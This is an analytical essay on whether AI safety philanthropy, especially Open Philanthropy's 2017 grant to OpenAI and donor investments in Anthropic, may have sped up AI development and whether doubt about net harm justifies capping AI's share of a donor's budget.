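# Could AI safety philanthropy do net harm, and is that a reason to cap it?

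## What is the argument for limiting AI safety funding because it might do harm?

AI safety philanthropy is money that donors grant, or invest for charitable reasons, to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It funds research on making AI systems do what people intend, tests of what those systems can do, policy work, and training for people to do any of this. Some critics argue that the money may have backfired by bringing powerful AI closer and by helping, early on, companies that are now racing to build it. A few of them conclude that a donor who cannot tell whether the next AI grant will help or hurt should limit AI's share of the budget and put the rest into other causes.

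Much of the dispute concerns a single donor, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It said it changed its name because of its growing role as an adviser to other large donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025), though Moskovitz and Tuna still supply most of the money. The total given so far is $7 billion, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

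AI takes a fast-growing share of Coefficient Giving's funding. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Commitments in August 2026 alone were $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Coefficient directed a little over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), so AI's share that year was about a third. The share for 2026 is harder to pin down, but about half is a fair guess. Smith reports that Coefficient expects to give $2 billion, and TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) adds that about half of this is a one-off $1 billion for the global health charities that GiveWell recommends. These sums do not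 quite fit together, probably because the AI figure includes grants that will pay out over several years.

A ceiling would limit AI's share of the budget whatever the estimated value of the next grant. At 30% of a $2 billion budget, it would allow $600 million and cut at least $400 million from the current plan. Few other donors could fill the gap quickly, since Coefficient Giving describes its own and Good Ventures' money as a concentrated share of all AI safety philanthropy.

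### Four terms

*Expected value* is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A grant with a 60% chance of saving ten lives and a 40% chance of causing ten deaths has an expected value of two lives saved.

*Sign uncertainty* is doubt about whether an action's total effect is good or bad. For example, a donor who pays to train machine-learning researchers may not know whether the graduates will make AI safer or simply build it faster. Doubt about whether a purchase of malaria nets will save 50 lives or 500 is different, because it concerns only the size of the effect.

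*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* gives the example of AI companies, which have commercial reasons to stop their models from causing harm that leads to lawsuits or regulation. They will pay for a certain amount of safety work whoever does it, so a person who does that work adds roughly nothing. The same test applies to harm. If a company would have raised the money elsewhere on the same terms and at the same time, the donor who supplied it did not speed the company up.

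*Acceleration* means making more capable AI systems exist sooner. For example, a grant accelerates a model by a year if it lets a company finish the model in 2029 instead of 2030. The worry is that researchers then have less time to make the systems safe, and governments have less time to write rules. *Capabilities* are what AI systems can do, as opposed to how safely they do it. A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

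### Worldview diversification is a different argument

Coefficient already divides its money among causes under a policy it calls worldview diversification. People who want to limit AI's share sometimes borrow the policy's language, but the original reasons for the policy have little to do with harm. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky explained why the organisation he co-founded puts significant money behind several worldviews at once. He defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving.

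His example compares malaria nets with corporate campaigns to keep hens out of cages. GiveWell estimated at the time that its top charity, which distributes the nets, could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that the campaigns could spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. A donor who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a human's should think the campaigns about 10,000 times better. If hens do not suffer in a way that matters morally, the campaigns achieve nothing. The two would be about equally good only by a strange coincidence.

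Karnofsky first gives the case against splitting the budget between worldviews. If one worldview looks 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1% to 10% chance that it is right is enough to justify giving it the entire budget. This reasoning assumes a donor who cares only about expected value and doesn't mind the risk of achieving nothing. He accepts this assumption, writing that Open Philanthropy "aims to be risk neutral" in this sense. A foundation whose grants fail faces no further penalty, unlike an investor who loses everything and goes bankrupt.

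Karnofsky then argues that a risk-neutral donor should often split their money among worldviews anyway, if they find several plausible enough that their expected values are broadly similar, and if returns fall steeply as more money goes into any one of them. His rough guess for causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk was that, past a certain point, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a standard sum does 5 units of good under the best and 1 unit under each of the other nine. Spreading ten such sums evenly yields 5 + 9 = 14 units, while putting all ten into the best yields 2 × 5 = 10. Splitting therefore does more good even if the donor gives no weight to caution. Karnofsky acknowledges that this no longer holds if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude.

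He gave other reasons for spreading money across causes. If people with different values bargained before knowing which of them would become rich, they might agree that whoever did would fund everyone's favourite cause up to the point of diminishing returns. Staff who know many fields can change course quickly if the organisation changes its mind. Working in several areas also makes the organisation useful to more donors and gives it a better chance of learning whether its judgement is good. He thought the policy suited large funders but made no sense for an individual giving $100, or even $100,000, a year.

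Karnofsky allows that indirect effects could make a worldview much worse than it looks, but none of his arithmetic depends on funding doing net harm. The bad outcome he discusses is to "accomplish very little", and when he imagines that one of the ten estimates is badly wrong, he sets the true value of that worldview at zero. A donor could accept the whole essay and still have no view on whether doubt about harm is a reason to limit AI funding.

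The essay contains material for a separate case for restraint, which is that additional funding may do little good even if no grant does harm. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year would probably cover the best opportunities in a field like AI risk, and Coefficient now commits well over ten times that. If the field had not grown, the extra money would achieve very little. Coefficient says it is finding many projects worth funding and is limited mainly by its staff's time.

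### The argument in five steps

The argument from possible harm has no canonical text. Put in order, its steps are these:

1. AI safety money has plausibly sped up AI or strengthened frontier labs.
2. The harm from this could be as large as the benefit.
3. Nobody can say with confidence which of the two is larger.
4. Other causes are more surely good.
5. So a donor should limit the share of giving that goes to AI.

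Step 1 is a historical claim. Critics point above all to Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI and to early investors in Anthropic who had a record of concern about AI risk. They also point to safety research that turned out to make AI products more useful. Each example depends on a claim about counterfactual impact, which is harder to establish than who funded whom.

Step 2 relies on the same reasoning that draws donors to AI in the first place. Berger told Smith that the organisation took up the subject early on because it was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Large stakes justify attention to a problem, but they justify a particular grant only if it pushes in the right direction, because they increase both the benefit of a grant that helps and the harm of one that backfires. Someone who thinks AI might shape everything that comes after it cannot also treat speeding it up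 by a year as a small side effect. This doesn't show that the harm is as large as the benefit, but the usual case for AI safety gives no reason to assume that the harm is small.

Step 3 can be read in two ways. One donor may estimate that good and harm are about equally likely. Another may think the evidence supports no estimate, so that any probability of harm between, say, 35% and 65% would be equally defensible. The first donor can calculate an expected value, but it is not obvious what the second should do.

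Step 4 is the safest of the five for near-term effects, because nets prevent malaria. But some of the people who are unsure whether AI safety work does net good or net harm are unsure because its consequences over centuries are too tangled to predict. The same is true of saving a child from malaria. Anyone who argues from the unpredictability of the far future therefore has to explain why the argument doesn't also apply to nets, perhaps by giving more weight to foreseeable effects. The narrower argument, that safety work might speed up AI, avoids this problem because nobody has suggested that malaria nets do that.

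The weakest part of the argument is the move to step 5. A donor who maximises expected value gives the next dollar to AI only if it would do more good there than elsewhere. Diminishing returns will usually lead such a donor to split their giving, but the split shifts as opportunities change, whereas a ceiling holds even when the next AI grant looks like the best option. Steps 1 to 4 justify a ceiling only with a further premise, such as a principle that causing harm is worse than failing to do an equal amount of good, or a reason to distrust the donor's own estimates.

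### How strong a claim, and which remedy?

People who say that AI safety funding "might be net negative" can mean different things. The weakest claim is that harm is *possible*. This is true of nearly any ambitious grant, including grants for medical research, so it justifies only careful review before giving.

A bolder version of the argument is that harm is *about as likely as benefit*. Suppose a grant does an amount of good V with probability p, and otherwise does an equal amount of harm. Its expected value is pV − (1 − p)V, or (2p − 1)V. At p = 50% this is zero, so a malaria charity is clearly better. But if V is 100 times the good that the same money would do through malaria nets, the AI grant is better once p passes 50.5%, and at 49.5% its expected harm is as large as the good the nets would have done. Nobody can estimate p to within half a percentage point, so when the stakes are this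 high, uncertainty about the sign is as much a problem for someone who wants to block the grant as for someone who wants to fund it.

The boldest version of the argument is that AI safety grants have negative expected value. If that is true of such grants in general, the right share is zero and a ceiling is far too lenient, since a donor who holds AI to 20% of the budget would still be spending a fifth of it on making the world worse. The mild claim is too weak to justify a ceiling. If any version justifies one, it is the claim that harm and benefit are roughly balanced, combined with a donor's dislike of that risk.

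Instead of capping AI grants, a donor could pause them until better evidence arrives. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that a donor who is unsure should keep a research programme going, because ending one is much easier than starting one. One reader replied that the opposite is often true, because an activity can be very hard to end once people draw a salary for it, especially if outsiders cannot judge its worth. Both points seem right, since a halt can scatter a research team in months, while a field can keep its funding after the reasons for it have gone. The harm done by a pause also depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. Coefficient thinks this could happen within a few years, and that a dollar today is worth more to a growing organisation than a dollar in two years, since hiring and planning take time. On that view, the evidence might arrive after the decisions it was supposed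 to inform.

The remaining remedy is to ban certain kinds of grants, such as those to frontier labs or for research with obvious commercial uses. A ban fits the complaint about past grants more closely than a cap on total funding does. If a few identifiable decisions to back AI companies caused the damage, a cap would reduce harmless grants along with harmful ones, and a donor could still repeat the same mistake within it.

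### Who argues this, and how far they go

The argument for spreading effort across causes because AI safety work might do more harm than good comes mostly from within effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Some of its proponents have worked on AI safety. The broadest version rests on two doubts. First, the consequences of trying to steer the long-term future are too complex to forecast, and the OpenAI grant is the standard example of how a well-meant decision can go wrong. Second, moral theories disagree about what would count as success. If humanity survives, it might carry factory farming to other planets, which some views would count as a catastrophe. The proposed response is to spread effort across different worldviews, an approach called worldview diversification. Proponents mainly advise individuals choosing careers,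 who might earn money to donate to several causes or work on improving how the movement sets its priorities. They do not go as far as claiming that AI safety work is harmful.

Critics quickly noticed that this version confuses believing that AI safety work is slightly more likely to help than to harm with having no settled belief either way. Only the first belief gives a reason to put some money in. A donor who has no idea whether a cause helps has no more reason to give it a tenth of the budget than to give it nothing, or to fund its opponents, so that donor would leave AI safety out of the portfolio. A donor who thinks the work is slightly more likely to help has a small positive expectation multiplied by very large stakes, which is the ordinary case for funding AI safety. A partial allocation can still be right, but it has to be justified by diminishing returns or risk aversion.

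Other, harsher critics see DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as products of the movement that worried about AI risk, and conclude that the movement's efforts to attract people and money have probably done net harm so far. That is not necessarily a reason to refuse the next grant, because there is now so much commercial money in AI that a donor is likely less able to speed it up than ten years ago. Several people who think badly of the movement's history still support safety work.

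AI safety funding might also do harm if the safety work succeeds. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) describes how its author hesitated in 2015 to give to any AI safety organisation, out of concern that AI which faithfully served human wishes might be bad for animals. The author gave this concern less attention for some years but had returned to it by 2025, now treating the question of how to make transformative AI go well for non-humans too as a problem to work on, and using it to judge which AI projects deserve money.

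Nobody appears to have proposed a numerical cap, such as 20% or 30%, because of doubt about whether AI safety funding does more good than harm. People who make this argument say "diversify", decline to fund particular organisations, or want the whole enterprise to stop. Philanthropists do use fixed limits for other purposes. For example, Coefficient and Good Ventures cap their support for GiveWell's operations at 20% of its operating expenses, which limits GiveWell's reliance on them but doesn't restrict funding for a cause. Coefficient's stated policy on AI is nearly the opposite of a cap. It expects to turn down many proposals, including good ones, but otherwise to "keep scaling as long as we keep finding opportunities worth backing".

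## What did the 2017 grant to OpenAI buy, and what would have happened without it?

Critics who say that AI safety money helped start the race usually begin with Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, at $10 million a year. The money was general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked, and most of its work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI. The grant also began a partnership in which Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance.

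Open Philanthropy said openly that it was paying mainly for the chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety, not for research. It wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", but added that general support would probably do good even without the partnership. Defenders of the grant tend to quote the remark about partnership, while critics tend to quote the one about general support.

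Open Philanthropy believed that a few companies were openly trying to build AI that would transform society, and that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading two. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI might matter far more than any group that only worked on reducing risk. It expected that being close to OpenAI would teach it about the field and give safety research more standing among mainstream researchers. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, policy analysis and good basic research. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the partnership.

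Open Philanthropy mentioned an old disagreement with OpenAI about how widely to distribute powerful AI. It did not discuss whether $30 million of general support for an AI lab would make AI arrive sooner, which is now the main question in the debate.

Open Philanthropy promised informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years, before any renewal. It would assess whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and whether its leaders still saw the risks the same way. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any of these reviews.

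Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure doesn't settle whether these ties affected the decision. Open Philanthropy said it had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the labs to get close to, and OpenAI employed at least two of those advisers. But a funder who wants influence inside a company will usually look for one where it already knows people.

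### How much of OpenAI's money was it?

The grant was 23% of the $130.5 million that donors gave OpenAI from 2016 to 2019. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show donations of $13.8 million in 2016, $33.2 million in 2017, $49.9 million in 2018 and $33.6 million in 2019. OpenAI (2024) reported a similar total, with less than $45 million from Elon Musk, one of its founders, and more than $90 million from everyone else. So the grant was at most a third of what donors other than Musk provided. PBS reports that Musk gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017.

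The grant mattered more in some years than in others. Much of what outsiders know about the timing comes from private notes and sworn testimony about OpenAI's finances, which came out in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late.

In November 2017 Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, noted that it needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces the notes. If he was right, the first instalment of the grant had little effect on the pace of research, at least at that moment.

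By 2018, however, Musk had stopped his quarterly gifts of $5 million after failing to get his way over OpenAI's future. According to Piedmont Exedra, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that this left it very little time before the cash ran out. OpenAI raised just under half of the $100 million it sought that year, and *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* lists Good Ventures among the major donors.

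Brockman wrote his notes for himself, whereas Altman was defending a lawsuit and had reason to stress the damage that Musk's withdrawal had done. But OpenAI's financial accounts support what Altman said about 2018. OpenAI spent $51.5 million that year and ended it with net assets of $2.2 million, enough for about two weeks at the same rate. Without Good Ventures' money, its net assets would have been far below zero unless it had spent less or found another donor.

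OpenAI reported in *Schedule O*, a note attached to its 2018 tax return, that a donor had pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. The sum matches the last two instalments of the grant, but OpenAI did not name the donor, who may not have been Good Ventures. The grant supplied 40% of OpenAI's donations in its tightest year if Good Ventures was that donor, or 20% if Good Ventures paid on the announced schedule.

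### The case against the grant

Within weeks of the announcement, Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that people worried about AI had funded the thing most likely to make the problem worse. He thought DeepMind had been well ahead of everyone else, and that a lab with a comfortable lead has time to stop and check its work before doing anything dangerous. But once there is a credible rival, each lab has a reason to cut corners on safety in case the other gets there first, and publishing results, as OpenAI had promised to do, helps more rivals catch up.

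Ben Hoffman thought it more likely that neither lab was working on anything close to superintelligence. In that case, he wrote, the harm was distraction. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four AI safety groups combined, and it would take up a good part of the time Karnofsky had for the subject.

Several readers objected that Ben Hoffman had misjudged the field. Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious research groups before OpenAI existed, so OpenAI did not disturb a monopoly. One reader thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had done far more to start a race, because it humiliated Asian countries at a game that matters deeply there. Hoffman conceded that he might have overrated DeepMind, but said Open Philanthropy had apparently made the same mistake.

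His fear of a race looks more justified now than it did to those readers, because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off open competition among the largest technology companies. But his argument is mostly about OpenAI, not the grant. If OpenAI has been bad for the world, the grant did harm only to the extent that it made OpenAI bigger, faster or more reckless than it would otherwise have been.

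A later critic, in a forum post written after OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove Altman, made a longer list of objections. The critic argued that the grant had little effect on governance, let OpenAI present its products as safer than they were, encouraged people who cared about safety to work there, and gave money directly to an organisation whose stated goal was to build human-level AI. They thought all of this was foreseeable because companies rarely turn down large profits, and concluded that the people responsible had shown poor judgement and that outsiders should re-examine their other big decisions. Other forum members replied that even if the grant turned out badly, the post did not show that it was an obvious mistake at the time.

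A simpler argument, which relies less on hindsight, weighs any speed-up in the AI race against any gain in OpenAI's focus on alignment. One supporter called the grant quite possibly the best Open Philanthropy ever made. A sceptic answered that if the money sped up the race by even 0.001%, the harm could outweigh the good. The supporter replied that a 0.001% speed-up would be well worth accepting for an OpenAI that was 5% more focused on alignment, although the true speed-up was probably much larger. On reflection, the sceptic guessed that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than a 5% gain in focus would do good, but added that a decent counterargument might change their mind.

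These percentages are easier to judge as time. If the race to transformative AI takes ten years, 0.001% of it is about 53 minutes, and 0.1% is about three and a half days. Research funding of $30 million in 2017 could very likely have moved something by an hour, but it is less clear whether it could have moved anything by three and a half days.

### Moskovitz's reply

Moskovitz, who funded the grant, has publicly answered its critics. He sees effectively no chance that OpenAI would never have existed without the grant, though he thinks many of them imagine this was possible. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have done its 2019 fundraising and created its for-profit arm earlier. Alternatively, the other early donors might have given more. He hopes that the grant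 slowed things down, and is "quite skeptical" that it sped them up.

Careful critics of the grant suppose that without it OpenAI would have had less money, or have accepted worse terms from someone else, and so would have moved more slowly. Few of them claim that the grant got OpenAI started, since OpenAI had already spent $11.2 million in 2016.

At 2018's rate of spending, $20 million to $30 million lasts about five to seven months, so without that money OpenAI would have had to move its 2019 fundraising to the second half of 2018. In his notes from November 2017, Brockman guessed that investors would see OpenAI very differently after two projects, a robot hand and a team of programs that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI showed both in the summer of 2018, so it would have had results to show investors in an earlier round, though fewer than it had by 2019.

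Few investors were eager to fund OpenAI. In 2019, when it still had no clear commercial model, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. He told Fortune (2026) that this was twice the size of any initial investment he had made in 40 years, and that he sent his own investors a letter of apology because he knew the deal looked "foolhardy". His investment supports Moskovitz's case by showing that someone was willing to fund OpenAI. But OpenAI depended on finding one unusually bold investor, and it could not have been sure of finding him six months earlier.

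The weakest part of Moskovitz's reply is his suggestion that OpenAI could also have drawn on the "up to $1B" that its original backers had promised. Musk had urged the founders to announce a $1 billion commitment and offered to cover whatever others did not, but OpenAI's donors gave less than a seventh of that in total. In late 2017 Musk was withholding money during a dispute over control, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman paid for salaries and operations in the meantime. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Altman's testimony that Musk's departure created doubts about whether OpenAI could raise money at all.

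That argument suggests a possibility Moskovitz didn't mention, that the grant affected who controlled OpenAI as well as how fast it progressed. In the autumn of 2017 Musk wanted to run OpenAI, hold a majority of the equity and control the board at first, and he later proposed merging it into Tesla. With less money, OpenAI would have found it harder to refuse him. Musk probably wouldn't have gained control even then, because Reid Hoffman was willing to step in, and nobody knows whether AI under Musk would have come sooner or been less safe.

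One critic asked why OpenAI would give up something apparently as valuable as a board seat if it had other ways of getting the money. Moskovitz replied that large early backers routinely get seats, and that Altman's attitude had been closer to "we'd love to have you. no worries if not." If OpenAI needed the money that little, the grant can't have sped it up much, but it also gave Open Philanthropy little say over what OpenAI did. A defender then has to believe that Karnofsky's influence came from the force of his arguments and his good relations with the founders, because a threat to withhold $10 million a year would have meant little.

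### Drawing balls from an urn

The best objection to Moskovitz, made by one of his critics, is that frontier research is unpredictable, so a lab cannot plan to have an impressive model ready on the day its money runs out. The critic compared the research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million, and one ball in a hundred represents a model impressive enough to attract much larger investment, so a lab with more money gets more draws.

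A lab with $100 million, roughly what OpenAI's donors gave from 2016 to 2019 apart from the grant, gets 100 draws. If each draw has a 1% chance of winning, the chance of at least one winner is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Another $30 million brings the total to 130 draws and the chance to 72.9%. So the grant, which some people call trivial, adds a substantial 9.5 percentage points to the chance of success.

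Now suppose the lab can draw on the promised $1 billion. Its chance of success is already above 99.99%, and another $30 million adds about a thousandth of a percentage point. The critic agreed that the effect must be small if OpenAI had access to much more money. So the critic and Moskovitz mostly disagreed about how much money OpenAI could have found elsewhere. Since the $1 billion never came, the urn is a better guide than Moskovitz allowed.

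He called it a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, a company that did only AI research for most of its existence, and had watched it raise money many times. In his experience, that took an investor who liked the story and a series of smaller results along the way. OpenAI needed to raise perhaps $30 million at any valuation, not to get a winning ball by a deadline. Raising $30 million takes a much less impressive model than raising $1 billion does.

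This reply is good but limited. A failed draw from the urn leaves nothing behind, but a failed experiment usually teaches researchers something, and a lab with such lessons and famous staff can often persuade someone to pay for more. If donors or investors had replaced half of the $30 million, the gain would fall from 9.5 points to 4.4. Earlier in the exchange, Moskovitz said he had seen many machine-learning companies raise money as straightforwardly as other start-ups. His critic answered that research meant to advance the field is much less predictable than work that applies known methods. Vicarious was a research lab, so the example partly answers that objection, but it is only one company.

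Even if the grant made the difference to OpenAI's success, it would have advanced the frontier of AI less than it advanced OpenAI. Had OpenAI failed, its researchers would have continued their work at Google or Facebook, and somebody would eventually have scaled up language models. Safety depends on when the most capable system appears at any lab, which the urn model doesn't cover.

### What happened to the board seat

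Karnofsky, whom Open Philanthropy had sent to look after safety, served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. During that time, by Altman's account, the board approved the for-profit subsidiary that let OpenAI sell equity to investors. This was OpenAI's largest step towards becoming an ordinary company. Karnofsky may have thought it was the best option available. OpenAI's founders had told Musk that they would eventually need $10 billion, and no charity was going to give them that.

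Karnofsky left OpenAI's board over a conflict of interest, since Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. Observers have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The three-year grant had ended by then, and its published terms did not give Open Philanthropy the right to choose his successor.

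Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky "was holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He added that legal reasons might prevent anyone from saying more. One forum member recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that Karnofsky's board seat had led to good changes, but that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing them. Neither Moskovitz nor the forum member named a decision that OpenAI would have made differently without Karnofsky.

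Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal. But he thought it highly debatable whether OpenAI had been a negative force, since a company in its place would probably have cared less about the risks. He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI's overall effect, because much of its purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He did not consider it one of Open Philanthropy's worse grants.

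That November, four of the board's six directors, including Toner, dismissed Altman for being "not consistently candid" with them. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered Altman a job, and within five days he was back as chief executive. Toner left the board, as did Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had been a director since 2018, according to Piedmont Exedra.

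According to Fortune (2024), the directors were commonly seen at first as bungling amateurs who had wronged Altman for no good reason. That view changed once Toner began to explain what had happened. She testified in May 2026 that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, and she described this as part of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026).

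Critics of the grant conclude that the board seat was worth little. Open Philanthropy had paid for influence over OpenAI's governance, but when the directors most concerned about safety dismissed Sam Altman, he was reinstated in less than a week. Some critics say the seat did harm, because the failed dismissal pushed the strongest advocates for safety off the board and because a respected funder's presence had made OpenAI look more responsible than it was.

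Defenders say the attempt to remove Altman could easily have worked. For a day or two, many forecasters thought he would stay out, and if he had, few of today's critics would call the effect on governance small. Others say the seat was a bargain in 2017 and the mistake came later, when people who cared about safety did too little to keep their seats on the board. Moskovitz thinks it is very hard to remove a powerful person without clear proof of wrongdoing.

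It is fair to judge the 2017 decision by what people could have known then, but the grant's effects depend on what happened later, and on those the critics have the stronger case. The board seat was supposed to give safety-minded people early knowledge of OpenAI's plans and some power to change them. By the end of 2022, the directors were learning about a major product from the internet. A year later, their power to dismiss the chief executive proved to be of little use because the staff could move to Microsoft. The defenders' strongest point is that Karnofsky may have done useful things between 2017 and 2021 that nobody is free to describe.

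In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. A supporter of the grant said that this alone had made the grant worthwhile. A sceptic replied that the promised amount would be a tiny fraction of the computing power OpenAI had by 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

Some of the same people still think a board seat is worth having. Christiano, one of the two researchers named in Open Philanthropy's disclosures, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026 and serves on its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it responds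 well.

### How much good did the seat have to do?

Nobody can measure the harm from the money or the good from the board seat, but we can work out how large one must be to balance the other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the grant had a 10% chance of bringing the frontier forward by 30 days and a 90% chance of making no difference. The expected acceleration is then 0.1 × 30 = 3 days.

The harm from losing three days of preparation depends on how much preparation time reduces risk. If having a year less to prepare adds one percentage point to the chance of an AI catastrophe, having three days less adds 3/365 of a point, which is 0.008 points, or about 1 in 12,000. On that assumption, the board seat had to reduce the chance of catastrophe by at least that much to offset the lost time.

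To see whether this is a lot to ask, suppose there was a 20% chance that OpenAI would build the system that mattered most, and a 10% chance that such a system would cause a catastrophe. OpenAI would then have accounted for 2 percentage points of risk, and the board seat had to remove 0.4% of that risk.

| Risk added by a year less to prepare | Cost of 3 days | Share of OpenAI's risk that the seat had to remove |
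|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.0008 points (1 in 120,000) | 0.04% |
| 1 point | 0.008 points (1 in 12,000) | 0.4% |
| 5 points | 0.04 points (1 in 2,400) | 2% |

If the grant's supporter was right that the board seat made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, and if each extra 1% of focus removed 0.1% of the risk, then the seat removed 0.5% of the risk. That reduction meets the threshold in the first two rows of the table but not in the last. Two people could agree about everything that happened at OpenAI and still disagree about the grant, because one of them values time more.

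The result is just as sensitive to the assumed three days of acceleration. If Moskovitz is right, the grant may have slowed AI down by delaying OpenAI's turn to investors. A 10% chance of a 30-day delay would bring the expected acceleration to zero, and any benefit from the board seat would then make the grant net positive.

The estimate could also be too low, because it counts only the money. The supporter who praised the grant so highly also thought that people who joined OpenAI for altruistic reasons had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. By this account, the money mattered little compared with the labour. Most of those people would have gone to OpenAI anyway, but if the grant's implicit endorsement accounted for just 1% of their effect, it brought powerful AI forward by 2 to 11 days, compared with 3 days for the money.

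To be worth making, the grant had to do slightly better than break even on risk, because the $30 million could have gone elsewhere. The critic who wrote after the failed dismissal noted that the money would have paid for an AI safety group the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about ten years at its 2017 budget. If spent on malaria nets, it would have saved 300,000 years of human life, at GiveWell's old estimate of $100 per year. That is a lot of good to give up, but it is small compared with the grant's possible effects on catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe would take an average of 40 years of life from each of eight billion people, a 1 in 12,000 chance of it is an expected loss of about 27 million years, roughly 90 times what the nets would have saved.

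## How far did AI safety donors help to create Anthropic?

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant, but it does not appear to have given Anthropic one. Instead, rich donors who worried about AI bought shares in Anthropic with their own money, and people from AI safety organisations went to work there. Grants helped only indirectly, by paying for the training and careers advice that led some of those people into the field.

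Critics who blame AI safety philanthropy for Anthropic tend to count donors' donations, their investments, and people's choices about where to work together. A cap would limit only the donations.

### The first two rounds

In May 2021, Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million (Anthropic 2021). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had worried about AI since 2009, led the round. The other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a charitable funder later renamed Polaris Ventures. Anthropic did not say how much each invested. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company expected to focus on research for now, though he also described its goal as building more capable systems and then deploying them.

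About a year later, when it had around 40 staff, Anthropic raised another $580 million. The round was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and also gave money to reduce the risks of AI. Tallinn invested again, but Anthropic did not list Moskovitz among the investors. FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares, which was 71% of the total raised in the two rounds.

FTX then collapsed. Its bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for $884 million and used the proceeds to repay customers, as Mathews and Goldman reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (2025). So the biggest early investment in Anthropic by anyone linked to AI safety earned nothing for safety charities.

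Moskovitz's investment, by contrast, is worth billions, according to a New York Times article reproduced in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. He also served as an observer on Anthropic's board, which let him attend meetings but not vote. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from a sale. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot tell whether the money will go to AI safety, malaria nets or something else.

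Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, in the largest share offering ever. That day, Moskovitz said he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He added that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and every other frontier company should slow down.

| When | Amount | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Tallinn, with Moskovitz and others |
| About a year later | $580 million | FTX, with Tallinn and others |
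| By April 2023 | $300 million | Google |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | $13 billion | Amazon |
| By June 2026 | $65 billion | A single private round |
| November 2026 | More than $80 billion | Public share offering |

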